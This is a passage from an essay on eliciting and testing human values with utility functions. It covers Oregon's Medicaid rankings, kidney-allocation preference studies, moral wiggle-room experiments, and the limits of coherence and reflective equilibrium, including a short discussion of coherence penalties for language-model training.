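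The survey's numbers do imply this. If using a wheelchair that somebody else controls is scored as a loss of 0.560, each year of life saved for a person in that state counts as 0.44 of a well-year. An operation that saves that person's life would have to cost less than half as much as the same operation on someone who is well to get the same rank. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that scores for some health states differed significantly between respondents who had experienced them and those who had not.

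By 1992 the survey had little influence on the list, but the categories raised a similar worry. Treatments that prevent death without full recovery came third, below maternity care, so patients whom doctors could save but not fully cure were in a lower category than those they could cure. Oregon dropped the survey's quality-of-life scores for a revised plan, which the Clinton administration approved in 1993.

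### A duty to rescue, or bad data?

David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the commission, thought the first list failed because cost-effectiveness itself leaves out something people care about. When a treatment could save someone who is about to die, people feel a duty to provide it, and they don't weigh that duty against many small benefits to others. Hadorn called this the rule of rescue.

Another physician, David Eddy, put more of the blame on how Oregon had carried out the analysis. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to Eddy in a medical journal, he pointed to errors in the cost data, vague descriptions of health states, a method applied to the wrong goal, and omitted values, including the rule of rescue. Both physicians thought the analysis left something out, but they disagreed about whether a better analysis could have included it.

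The data were bad enough to produce strange rankings. Oregon had adapted its survey from a California one that used a single description, with a single score, for toothache, a runny nose and the use of a hearing aid. In Oregon, 38% of respondents gave some logically inconsistent answers. Some scored a particular ailment above the "best" state, probably because they had forgotten the score they had given that state at the start. Eight people scored the best state below the worst.

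The survey's treatment of comas shows how a question can produce a misleading result even when people answer it carefully. The average loss for blackouts, seizures or coma was 0.114, compared with 0.370 for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea. Interviewers had asked respondents about somebody who was in hospital, bedridden, unable to eat without help, and also losing consciousness, and then about the same person without the loss of consciousness. The figure of 0.114 is the difference between the two answers. It is small because a person in such a bad state has little left to lose, not because respondents thought a coma was better than an upset stomach. Californians, who considered the problem in a different way, gave it a loss of 0.407.

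(The commission could have had good advice about this. Its expert advisers included Sarah Lichtenstein, whose experiments on gambling had shown how much people's preferences depend on the way a researcher asks for them.)

Small errors matter most for minor treatments. If the gain from capping a tooth is 0.05 instead of 0.1, its cost per well-year doubles to $160, and the appendix operation ranks above it. An error of that size is quite possible, since in the Californian survey the loss from wearing glasses was 0.101, nearly twice Oregon's figure.

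Better data would not remove the whole problem. With a gain of 0.05, it takes more than 200 capped teeth to outweigh a life, up from more than 100, but someone who accepts Hadorn's rule will object to any such number. She may have trouble explaining her own behaviour. A patient who has dental surgery under general anaesthetic accepts a tiny risk of death for a modest benefit, and if a few million people do the same, some of them will probably die. People therefore do trade lives against teeth when nobody knows whose life it will be, but they resist leaving a particular person to die when doctors could save her.

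A function defined only over well-years can't distinguish those two situations. Hadorn was right about this, and a more careful survey wouldn't have helped. The commission also tested and modified its cost-benefit method repeatedly before giving up on it, which gives him some further support. But the odd score for comas was still in the data that Congress's researchers analysed afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the strange rankings would have remained if the survey had been competent.

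### Turning judgements about patients into weights

Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. If Ben's sister can give to Clara, and Clara's husband can give to Ben, both patients can have a transplant. A computer searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most, and the choice between them determines who gets a kidney.

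Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to settle such ties by asking the public. They first asked 100 people to each name four facts about patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular fact to consider (80 for, 10 against), though the researchers had used it as their example. Health behaviour such as drinking came second (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9) and whether the patient had dependants (18 to 5). The researchers kept only the top three.

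They combined two levels of each into eight imaginary patients, and asked another 289 people to choose between every pair. A Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all 8,092 choices, gave each patient a score:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
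| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For the top two patients, the model predicts that people will choose the first 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, of the time.

Like the chatbots' answers, these scores measure how reliably people prefer one option, not how much better it is, so Freedman and colleagues don't treat the first patient as worth 360 of the last. Participants never had to choose between groups of different sizes, such as one young patient and three old ones, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties between sets with the same number of transplants. Oregon had less cautiously used scores for single health states to decide how many small benefits outweigh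 a life.

In simulations, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every type, while the one that broke ties this way matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed.

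Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't recommend using the scores in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and medical staff. The surveys asked people to choose between two patients at a time, but didn't ask whether they endorsed the resulting policy. Someone who chose the 30-year-old every time might still be unhappy to learn how rarely a 70-year-old who used to drink would get a kidney.

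### The same two patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked whether people would give the same answers on another day. They asked participants to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of kidney patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order to make the repetition harder to notice.

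In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, was underweight and had one elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three, was obese and had no dependants. The first would also be able to work fewer hours after the transplant than the second. Participants gave the kidney to the first patient 53% of the time.

The main results come from 52 people who answered at least half the questions in the second and larger of two studies. When one patient had a clear advantage, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. For three harder pairs, including the one above, they gave a different answer 12–14% of the time. In the first study, the rate for the hardest pair was about 10%. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time for all six pairs.

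A 14% rate matters because a survey that asks each question once doesn't reveal anyone's usual answer. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). But wavering can't explain most of the even split over that pair, because most people had a favourite and disagreed with each other about who it should be.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the hard pairs, they took longer when they gave their less usual answer (for the pair above, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They could also go back after each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. We would expect this from someone with a stable utility function and some randomness in her choices.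 But the finding is partly circular, because the repeated pairs were among the answers used to fit the weights. If a person kept switching between two patients, that would bring their fitted scores closer together, whatever her reason for switching.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than models of two different people (73.4%). The comparison is uneven, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. A better benchmark is an imaginary participant who always follows a fixed rule. Models of that participant's sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs. Agreement was nine points lower for real people, which suggests that some of them did weigh the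 patients differently from one day to the next.

### How people say they decide

A changed answer doesn't show what the person was thinking. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices, including those for two of the pairs that had produced so many changes. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their judgements.

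Half of the participants described rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. A weighted sum fitted to such a participant's choices will favour a patient with three children over one with two because of the extra child, a reason the participant would reject. Others counted waiting time only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

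Two people can also give the same fact the same weight for different reasons. One participant might count heavy drinking against a patient because it suggests he won't look after the new kidney, and another because he should have known better. Their choices will match until they hear about a patient who has completed treatment for alcoholism. The first should then drop her objection, but the second may not.

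At least seven participants ignored small differences between patients, even in things they cared about. This seems a sensible way to simplify a hard decision, but it can lead to a cycle. Suppose that someone gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life, unless the difference is under five years, in which case she gives it to whoever has waited longer:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
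|---|---|---|
| Paul | 10 | 7 |
| Quinn | 14 | 5 |
| Rosa | 18 | 3 |

She picks Paul over Quinn and Quinn over Rosa, because in each case the gains are close and the first patient has waited longer. But she picks Rosa over Paul, because Rosa would gain eight more years. No utility function fits these choices, although she has applied one rule throughout and might defend it on reflection.

People may describe their own thinking wrongly, and 20 interviews can't show how common these rules are. But the interviews suggest what to ask when somebody rejects a recommendation. They also suggest that accepting a function's advice is different from letting it decide. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought artificial intelligence could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

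### What to do when someone rejects a recommendation

Suppose Anna sits on a hospital committee, and a function fitted to her earlier answers recommends a patient she thinks is the wrong choice. The data may be bad, the function may leave out something she cares about, or she may not have had a settled view when the researcher first asked.

Bad data are the easiest to check, because correcting them should remove the objection. Anna may have misunderstood a scale, or the doctors may have overestimated how many years the patient would gain. Oregon's score for comas was a mistake of this kind. Anyone who saw how the survey had produced it would want to replace it, without having to change their moral views.

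If Anna still objects after the correction, the function probably leaves something out. Oregon's wheelchair score had both faults. It was over seven times as large as the Californian figure of 0.077, probably mainly because of how the questions fitted together. With the Californian figure, a year of life saved for somebody in that kind of wheelchair would count as 0.923 instead of 0.44. That is much closer to 1, but anyone who thinks everyone's life is equally worth saving will still object.

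Adding the missing consideration can be difficult. If Oregon had counted every year of life as 1, with or without a disability, curing paralysis would have counted as no gain. To avoid this, the function's numbers must depend on whether the treatment saves a life or improves one, not only on the patient's health afterwards. As with the last apple, the researcher should then test the new version on fresh cases. If it fixes only the case Anna complained about, he has just adjusted the result for that case, as the commissioners risked doing when they moved treatments by hand.

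To find out whether Anna's view was settled, he has to ask her about the same patients again some weeks later, without telling her anything new. If she then prefers the other patient and can't say why, neither better data nor an extra consideration will help. But if she has a reason for changing her mind and her new answer lasts, it may represent her better than her first one. Keswani and colleagues describe the four people who changed their opinions as learning while they talked.

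If Anna wavers repeatedly, she may find the patients almost equally deserving, or she may have no way to compare a longer life with a longer wait. The small-improvement test for the two job offers works here too. If she still wavers when the first patient would gain several more years of life, a single number for each patient would be misleading.

The hospital has to give the kidney to somebody in either case, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent even if the person choosing is. If Anna has no settled preference, the committee could use a lottery or give the kidney to whoever has waited longest. It would then have to defend that rule on its own merits, because it couldn't justify the choice by saying the function represents what Anna values.

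## Checking for self-serving values

A utility function can fit a man's choices, predict new ones and have his approval, and still describe someone who serves himself at other people's expense. Martin runs the December collection in Anna's office and tells everyone that people on good salaries should give what they can. An experimenter offers him the same two budgets as Anna, first $60 to divide with a stranger and then $40 with every gift doubled. He keeps all the money both times. These choices are cynical, in the sense that they serve him and contradict the values he professes.

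Coherence does not rule out self-serving choices. Martin kept every dollar in both rounds, which is enough to pass GARP, while Anna failed after giving money away both times.

### Selfish, spiteful or slightly generous

Suppose Martin maximizes

U = his own money + w × the stranger's money

If w, the weight he puts on the stranger's money, is 0, he is selfish. If w is −0.5, he is spiteful and would pay up to 50 cents to destroy a dollar of the stranger's. If w is 0.4, he cares about the stranger a little. Giving away a dollar costs him $1 and adds w to his utility in round 1, or 2w in round 2, so he keeps everything in both rounds whenever w is below 0.5. All three functions therefore fit his choices perfectly. If his gifts were tripled, he would give if w were 0.4. But he would still give nothing if w were 0 or −0.5, so no budget on which giving costs money can show whether he is selfish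 or spiteful.

To tell them apart, the experimenter has to let Martin hurt the stranger at a small cost to himself. A second question, in which he can help at a small cost, picks out the slightly generous man:

| Martin's function | $40 for him and $20 for the stranger, or $39 and nothing? | $40 for him and nothing for the stranger, or $39 and $20? |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (w = −0.5) | $39 and nothing | $40 and nothing |
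| Selfish (w = 0) | $40 and $20 | $40 and nothing |
| Slightly generous (w = 0.4) | $40 and $20 | $39 and $20 |

The difference matters when deciding whether to let Martin distribute the food bank's money. If none of the money can reach him, selfishness would give him no reason to distribute it badly, but spite would.

### Students who keep, share or maximize the total

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran this kind of test on 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner under eight or eleven different budgets. A token was worth between one and four points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters then paid out one randomly chosen decision.

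Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied GARP exactly, and all but three of the rest had a CCEI above 0.95. Andreoni and Miller therefore describe over 98% as consistent with maximizing a utility function. The test was reasonably powerful, since 78% of simulated random choosers failed it with eight budgets and 95% with eleven.

Many students followed one of three simple functions exactly. Some kept everything, some always equalized the two payoffs, and some gave each token to whoever would get more points for it, which maximizes the total. Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to whichever function came closest. *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game* (Xue and Ohtsubo, 2020) repeated the experiment with two groups of Japanese undergraduates, one playing for small sums and the other for sums about five times as large. In the first group, 85% satisfied GARP exactly, and in the second, 81%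 did.

| What the student maximizes | American students, exact fit | American students, closest fit | Japanese students, small sums | Japanese students, larger sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 22.7% | 47.2% | 15.6% | 32.8% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| The total | 6.2% | 22.4% | 11.7% | 17.2% |

The Japanese students look much more egalitarian, but the groups also differed in what they studied and how much they could win, so culture may not be the reason. Whatever the reason, all three functions are coherent. Andreoni and Miller set out to show that generosity could be as rational as selfishness, and their result also implies the reverse.

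They also looked for spite. For example, they told each of 34 students that the student would get 10 points and the partner 130, then let the student choose what a point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student gets $1 and the partner $13. A selfish student will choose 10 cents. A student with the spiteful function above would score 1 − 6.50 = −5.50 at that value, so he would make the points worthless and leave both with nothing.

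Eight of the 34 students chose a price below 10 cents at least once, mostly when their partner would get more than they would. Only one ever chose zero. Some of the eight may have disliked falling behind without wishing their partners harm, since a price of 5 cents cuts the gap from $12 to $6. Ordinary budgets would not have revealed this, because on them a student always gains by giving less.

### Free information that many people decline

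Martin kept the money openly. Other people give when they can see that somebody needs it, but take care not to see. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested for this with a choice between two options:

| | Chooser gets | Recipient gets, if their interests conflict | Recipient gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

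When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 26% took A. Another group knew only that the two cases were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which case they were in, for free and without anyone else knowing whether they had clicked, but 44% chose without looking. In this group, 63% of the choosers whose interests did conflict took A. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people in the first group had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

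To test whether people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had done what. Of the choosers who could look, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of those took the $6. The study had only 27 choosers across both versions, but later work supports it. A meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), *Ignorance by choice*, covers 6,531 participants, 40% of whom avoided the information. Having the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

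Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that the rate ranges from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that small changes to the wording or the default option can have large effects. It would therefore be rash to infer a fixed amount of hypocrisy from any one of these rates.

### Why a fair-minded person should look

Suppose a woman cares only about who gets how much money. She would choose B if she knew that A hurt the recipient, and A if she knew that it helped. Write u(5, 5) for the utility of $5 for her and $5 for the recipient, and so on. Her expected utilities are

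Look, then choose: ½u(5, 5) + ½u(6, 5)

Take A without looking: ½u(6, 1) + ½u(6, 5)

The second terms are the same, and she prefers $5 each to $6 and $1, so by independence she must prefer to look. Taking B without looking is also worse than looking, because she might end up with $5 and $1 when she could have had $6 and $5.

So if people care only about the money each person gets, the only ones who can stay ignorant without contradicting themselves are those for whom the information would change nothing, such as people who would take the $6 anyway. In the informed group that was 26%, which leaves 18 of the 44 percentage points unexplained. (Different people took part in the two versions, so the experiment doesn't catch any individual in a contradiction.)

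### A taste for a clean conscience

The contradiction disappears if people also care about what their choices show about them. Suppose a man's utility is his own dollars plus a tenth of the recipient's, minus 3 if he knowingly takes A when it hurts the recipient, or minus 0.2 if he chooses not to look.

If he looks and finds a conflict, A is worth 6 + 0.1 − 3 = 3.1 and B is worth 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so he takes B. If he finds that their interests agree, he takes A, which is worth 6.5. Looking is therefore worth 6.0 on average. Taking A without looking is worth ½ × 6.1 + ½ × 6.5 − 0.2 = 6.1. He prefers not to look and would pay up to 10 cents to avoid finding out.

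The man's preferences satisfy every axiom if each outcome's description includes what he knew when he chose. As with the last apple, describing the outcomes more fully turns an inconsistency into a preference. But on average, he still gains 50 cents by not looking, and the recipient still loses $2. An adviser who faithfully served his utility function would hide the recipient's payoffs from him.

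Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, derive the size of such penalties instead of assuming them. In their model, a person has the utility

U = a(θW − c) − kI + μE(θ)

Here a is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, W is the benefit to others, and c is how much she loses by helping. Her concern for others is θ. The variable I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she doesn't, and k is how much she loses by looking. The last term is her self-image, where E(θ) is the estimate of her concern for others that she could later make from what she knew and did, and μ is how much that estimate matters to her.

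In the model, ignorance can work as an excuse even when people choose it. Only someone with no concern for others will take the money knowing that it hurts somebody, but the people who don't look include some who would have helped if they had known. Not looking therefore damages a person's self-image less than looking and taking the money would.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model in two experiments. In the first, 54% of choosers stayed ignorant when they could look before choosing. Others had to say what they would do in each case before they could look, and 26% of them stayed ignorant. People who cared only about outcomes would stay ignorant more often in the second group, because information is no use to them once they have chosen. The drop makes sense if people were avoiding a difficult choice and were otherwise curious. In the second experiment, only about four people in a group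 of 33 (12%) paid €0.50 to remain ignorant, but nobody who cares only about outcomes should pay anything.

### When coherence excludes a cynical act

A coherent utility function rules out a cynical act only if the preferences used to construct it already rank that act below another available act. Moving the cynical act to the top of any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of acts leaves the ranking complete and transitive, so some utility function still represents it. The same is true for gambles, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any assignment of utilities to the outcomes.

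Transitivity can rank a cynical act below a better one even if the person has never compared the two directly. Suppose Martin would rather give $20 to the food bank than keep it, and would rather keep it honestly than keep it and pretend he gave it away. By transitivity, he must prefer giving to pretending. But the axioms only extend his existing dislike of pretending to a new comparison, and they can extend a preference for pretending in the same way.

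Checking for coherence can also expose a hypocrite if the researcher counts both what the person says and what he does. Martin says he ranks giving above keeping, but he keeps what he could give. No utility function fits both his statement and his behavior, so the researcher has to drop one. Either choice leaves a coherent function, but the one based on Martin's behavior recommends keeping everything, while the one based on his statement rules that out.

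### Whether to believe words or deeds

Many economists would judge Martin's values by his actions rather than his speeches. They reason that if people say they want something but don't take an easy way to get it, they can't want it very much. Robin Hanson, for example, has argued that people care little about helping the distant future, since they could do so by saving money for it and almost never do. On this cynical reading, Martin gives his speeches for his own benefit too, because they make him look generous without requiring him to give anything up.

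The argument requires more than a cheap and easy way to act on a value. The person must also know about it, believe that it works and get round to using it. Someone who cares about the distant future may doubt that the money would survive for centuries, or that anyone would spend it well. Weakness and circumstance can also stop people from acting on their values. The smoker who asks his sister to hide his cigarettes knows what he wants but fails to do it, and Anna gives less than she would like partly because of her rent.

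Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how wrong the cynical reading can be. They repeated the moral wiggle room experiment and added a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers in that version gained nothing from A, so they needed no excuse for taking it. In the first of four studies, 67% declined to look in the usual version and about 54% in the new one. Concern for their image therefore explains only about a fifth of the avoidance in that study, and between 19% and 34% across all four. The usual method, which compares how many people stay ignorant with how many are selfish when informed, would have given an estimate of over half in the three studies that allow the comparison.

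In another variation, the chooser's decision affected only the recipient's payment, not her own. When Exley and Kessler displayed the payoffs, 92% of choosers picked the option that was better for the recipient. When choosers had to ask for the payoffs, 43–47% didn't ask. Since almost everyone helped when they could see the payoffs, not asking is weak evidence that a chooser didn't care what happened to the recipient. When choosers had to answer yes or no to whether they wanted to look, only 20–25% avoided the information, which suggests that much of the earlier avoidance came from laziness, confusion or inattention.

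These excuses don't obviously help Martin, who could see exactly what the stranger would get. But each innocent explanation implies that he would behave differently if something changed. If he is weak-willed, he should welcome an offer in January to take next December's gift straight from his salary. If he is short of money, he should give more after a pay rise, and if he doubts that the food bank does any good, evidence that it does should persuade him. If his behaviour stays the same in each case and the speeches continue, the cynical reading becomes the best explanation.

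People's actions can also make them look better than they are. A man who chooses $5 each when he knows the payoffs, but avoids learning them when he can, will look generous to a researcher who always shows him the payoffs. The researcher should therefore observe people both with and without an excuse for acting selfishly. As with Anna, Martin's actions are the better guide to his next gift. An adviser who prefers the values Martin would endorse on reflection has to explain why he believes Martin holds them.

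### Changing places with the stranger

Some conditions stronger than coherence do bear on self-serving choices. The British philosopher R. M. Hare drew one from what people commit themselves to when they make moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that saying someone ought to do something entails an instruction to do it. Anyone who sincerely agrees that Martin ought to give must therefore want Martin to give more than they want anything that conflicts with it.

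Hare also held that moral judgements are universalizable. Whoever makes one must make the same judgement about every situation with the same general features, no matter who is in which position. If Martin says that people on good salaries should give, he can't make an exception for himself. If he says instead that he ought to keep the $40, he must also want the other person to keep it when their positions are swapped and Martin is the stranger who could have received up to $80. A selfish man doesn't want that, so he can't sincerely make the judgement.

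The main objection is that some people will accept the consequences of applying their principles to themselves. Hare called such a person a fanatic, and discussed a Nazi who would agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. A milder fanatic might hold that nobody owes strangers anything, and be content to get nothing when he is the stranger. Martin fails the universalizability test if he makes an exception for himself, but passes if he sincerely believes that everyone should keep what they have. Hare later argued that anyone who fully imagined being the other person would come to want, as strongly as that person does, not to be treated that way in their place. The fanatic would then have to weigh that desire against his ideal. But it isn't obvious that vividly imagining a desire means acquiring it. Martin could also avoid the test by keeping the money without making any moral judgements.

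### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi turned a similar idea into a calculation. (Hammond approaches it by way of Hare's universal prescriptions and the Golden Rule.) An impartial observer ranks the options as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. If she satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, she ranks them by expected utility, which for Martin and the stranger is

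½ × Martin's utility + ½ × the stranger's utility

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their money, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. In round 1, the observer would divide the $60 equally. In round 2, where gifts double, she would have Martin keep $13.33 and give away the rest, so the stranger gets $53.33. Keeping everything is no longer the best choice in either round, even though Martin's utility depends only on his own money.

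The calculation depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, but the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiplied all Martin's utilities by 10, the observer would let him keep $39.22 of the $40. Somebody has to decide how much a dollar matters to each of them, and a self-serving person can claim that it matters a lot to him. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* criticizes Harsanyi's method of making this comparison, in which the observer imagines herself in each person's position.

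Even with a common scale, critics dispute what the total measures. Harsanyi took it to be the total welfare that utilitarians want to maximize. Mongin and Pivato (2018) discuss Sen's objection that the numbers in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory needn't measure how well off anyone is. In a separate paper, Mongin finds that some versions of Harsanyi's argument lead to a different formula for each observer, which is awkward for a theory of impartiality. Martin can also refuse to choose as if he might be the stranger, since he knows he isn't and no axiom of expected utility requires it.

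Spite causes a further difficulty. Suppose that utility is money, except that Martin has the spiteful function and loses half a unit for every dollar the stranger gets. In round 1, each dollar he gives away lowers his utility by 1.5 and raises the stranger's by 1. Because of his spite, an observer who counted both in full would tell him to keep everything. Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding antisocial preferences, as Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, but somebody then has to decide which preferences are antisocial.

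## Checking for harmful values

Martin keeps money that could have helped somebody, but another colleague, Victor, would give up money to do harm. He wants the families who use the food bank to go hungry, though he gains nothing from it. A utility function fitted to his preferences could pass the tests of fit, prediction and endorsement, and it would rank whatever leaves the most families hungry highest. Critics therefore object, correctly as a matter of mathematics, that a coherent model will rank harmful options highest if it is fitted to harmful preferences.

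### Anna's mirror image

Suppose that Anna's preferences about the food bank satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that Victor's are the exact reverse. Whenever she weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M, he weakly prefers M to L. His preferences then satisfy the axioms too:

- Completeness: Anna can compare any two lotteries, so Victor can as well.
- Transitivity: if Victor weakly prefers L to M and M to N, then Anna weakly prefers N to M and M to L. She must weakly prefer N to L, so he weakly prefers L to N.
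- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in Anna's ranking, it lies between them in Victor's. The lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B is also exactly as good as B for him.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one Anna weakly prefers, so it doesn't change which one Victor does.

By the theorem, some utility function represents Victor's preferences. If Anna's function is u, his can be −u, which changes the sign of every expected utility and so reverses the order of the lotteries:

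| What happens | Anna's utility | Victor's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Every family eats | 10 | −10 |
| Most families eat | 7 | −7 |
| No family eats | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the food bank can either feed most families for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of feeding all of them or none. Anna assigns the certain option a utility of 7 and the gamble an expected utility of 5, so she prefers the certain option. Victor's utility function is Anna's with the sign reversed, so he prefers the gamble, at −5, to the certain option, at −7. He weighs risks as carefully as she does, and nobody could exploit him through a cycle of trades, because his preferences contain no cycle. The axioms don't determine which of the two functions a person should have.

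(The anti-rational smoker had a reversed utility function too, but he also chose in a reversed way, so his behaviour looked normal. Victor is good at getting what he wants, and he does the opposite of what Anna does.)

David Hume made the philosophical version of this point in 1739, when he wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger isn't going against reason. He said the same of a generous preference, choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the least unease. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it depends on a false belief. If Victor wants the families to go hungry because he thinks they are cheating the food bank, evidence that they aren't should change his mind, but if he just wants them to go hungry, there is no false belief to correct.

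### A test that needs no human labels

Andrews reaches the same conclusion about tests for AI systems. He proposes scoring a language model by how far its answers violate the axioms, and using the score as a penalty in training. A developer can invent as many choice problems as she likes and check whether the answers fit together, without asking anyone what the right answers are. The method is therefore easy to run, but the score includes nobody's moral judgement. A model with Victor's preferences and a model with Anna's would both get a penalty of zero.

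Andrews calls coherence "in important respects value-neutral" and wants the penalty to supplement other kinds of training. Used alone, the penalty could make a model worse. A model with both kind and cruel dispositions could lower its penalty by losing the kind ones, and a model could consistently value some nationalities' lives above others. Greater coherence would also make a harmful model more effective, since its choices would no longer undo each other.

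### Three judgements that can't all stand

Someone might accept all this about Victor and still hope that coherence would correct an ordinary person who is mostly decent. Suppose a hospital manager makes three judgements:

1. It is wrong to leave an ordinary patient in severe pain when a cheap pill would relieve it.
2. The hospital owes prisoners whatever it owes ordinary patients.
3. It is not wrong to leave a prisoner in severe pain when a cheap pill would relieve it.

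Any two of these are consistent, but the three together are not. She can restore consistency by dropping any one of them:

| Judgement she drops | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Give the pill to everyone who needs it |
| 2 | Give it to ordinary patients only |
| 1 | Give it to nobody |

As with Ben's pizza toppings, consistency requires a change but doesn't determine which one. Most people hope she will drop the third judgement, but that is because they think it is the bad one.

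People have also made their values consistent on a large scale by keeping the harmful value and rejecting the good one. American abolitionists argued that slavery contradicted the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal, and they persuaded many people. But Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, removed the contradiction by rejecting equality. In an 1861 speech, he called the belief in racial equality an error and said the new government was founded on the opposite belief.

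A rule of changing as few judgements as possible can remove good judgements as well as harmful ones. If the manager also believes that prisoners deserve edible food, clean beds and honest doctors, her third judgement is the outlier, and the rule removes it. The same rule would remove Huckleberry Finn's reluctance to report Jim, which conflicts with nearly everything his neighbours have taught him, and leave him with a coherent defence of slavery.

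### Does reflection only return what someone puts in?

Moral philosophers rarely rely on consistency alone. Many use reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971. In this method, a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from outside ethics.

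Rawls knew that people's starting judgements could be distorted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he proposed that only "considered" judgements should enter the process. The person making them should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. These conditions exclude Martin's opinion about who should keep the $40. Because they don't restrict what someone concludes, they allow Victor's opinion about families in a distant town whom he will never see, if he knows the facts and is calm.

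Rawls also suggested discarding judgements that a person makes hesitantly, but this can remove the wrong ones. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. The filter would keep his firm prejudices and discard the hesitant judgements that might have led him to abandon them.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgements people find most convincing at the start are the most credible. If they aren't, making them coherent may just produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened the objection in 2010 by imagining someone whose considered judgements include the judgement that killing people at random is morally required, which nothing in the standard method rules out.

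Defenders reply that the critics overlook the process, in which someone considers every serious argument and may change her mind completely, as people do when they lose a religion or become convinced by Marx. That is a good answer to the charge that reflection merely tidies up old opinions, but it depends on the arguments persuading her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even the most elegant theory doesn't affect the result unless the person deliberating accepts it, so Victor can read every argument for feeding the hungry and find none of them convincing.

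A defender can also point out that the method needs calm, informed people, so anyone who relies on it has some reason not to recommend widespread terror. That reason might rule out random killings if they left everyone too frightened to think, but it wouldn't rule out secret killings or cruelty to a small group whose judgements nobody asks for.

Another defence compares the random killer to a scientist who starts with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist may follow scientific procedures and still reach absurd conclusions, and people don't blame science for that. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because other scientists can show the creationist fossils, which don't depend on anyone's opinions, while the killer's critics can mostly offer only judgements that he rejects.

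T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's strongest supporters, concedes that someone can be well informed, search conscientiously for equilibrium, and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. Others have to look at where her judgements diverged from theirs and ask who decided better, which in Victor's case would mean deciding whether hunger is bad.

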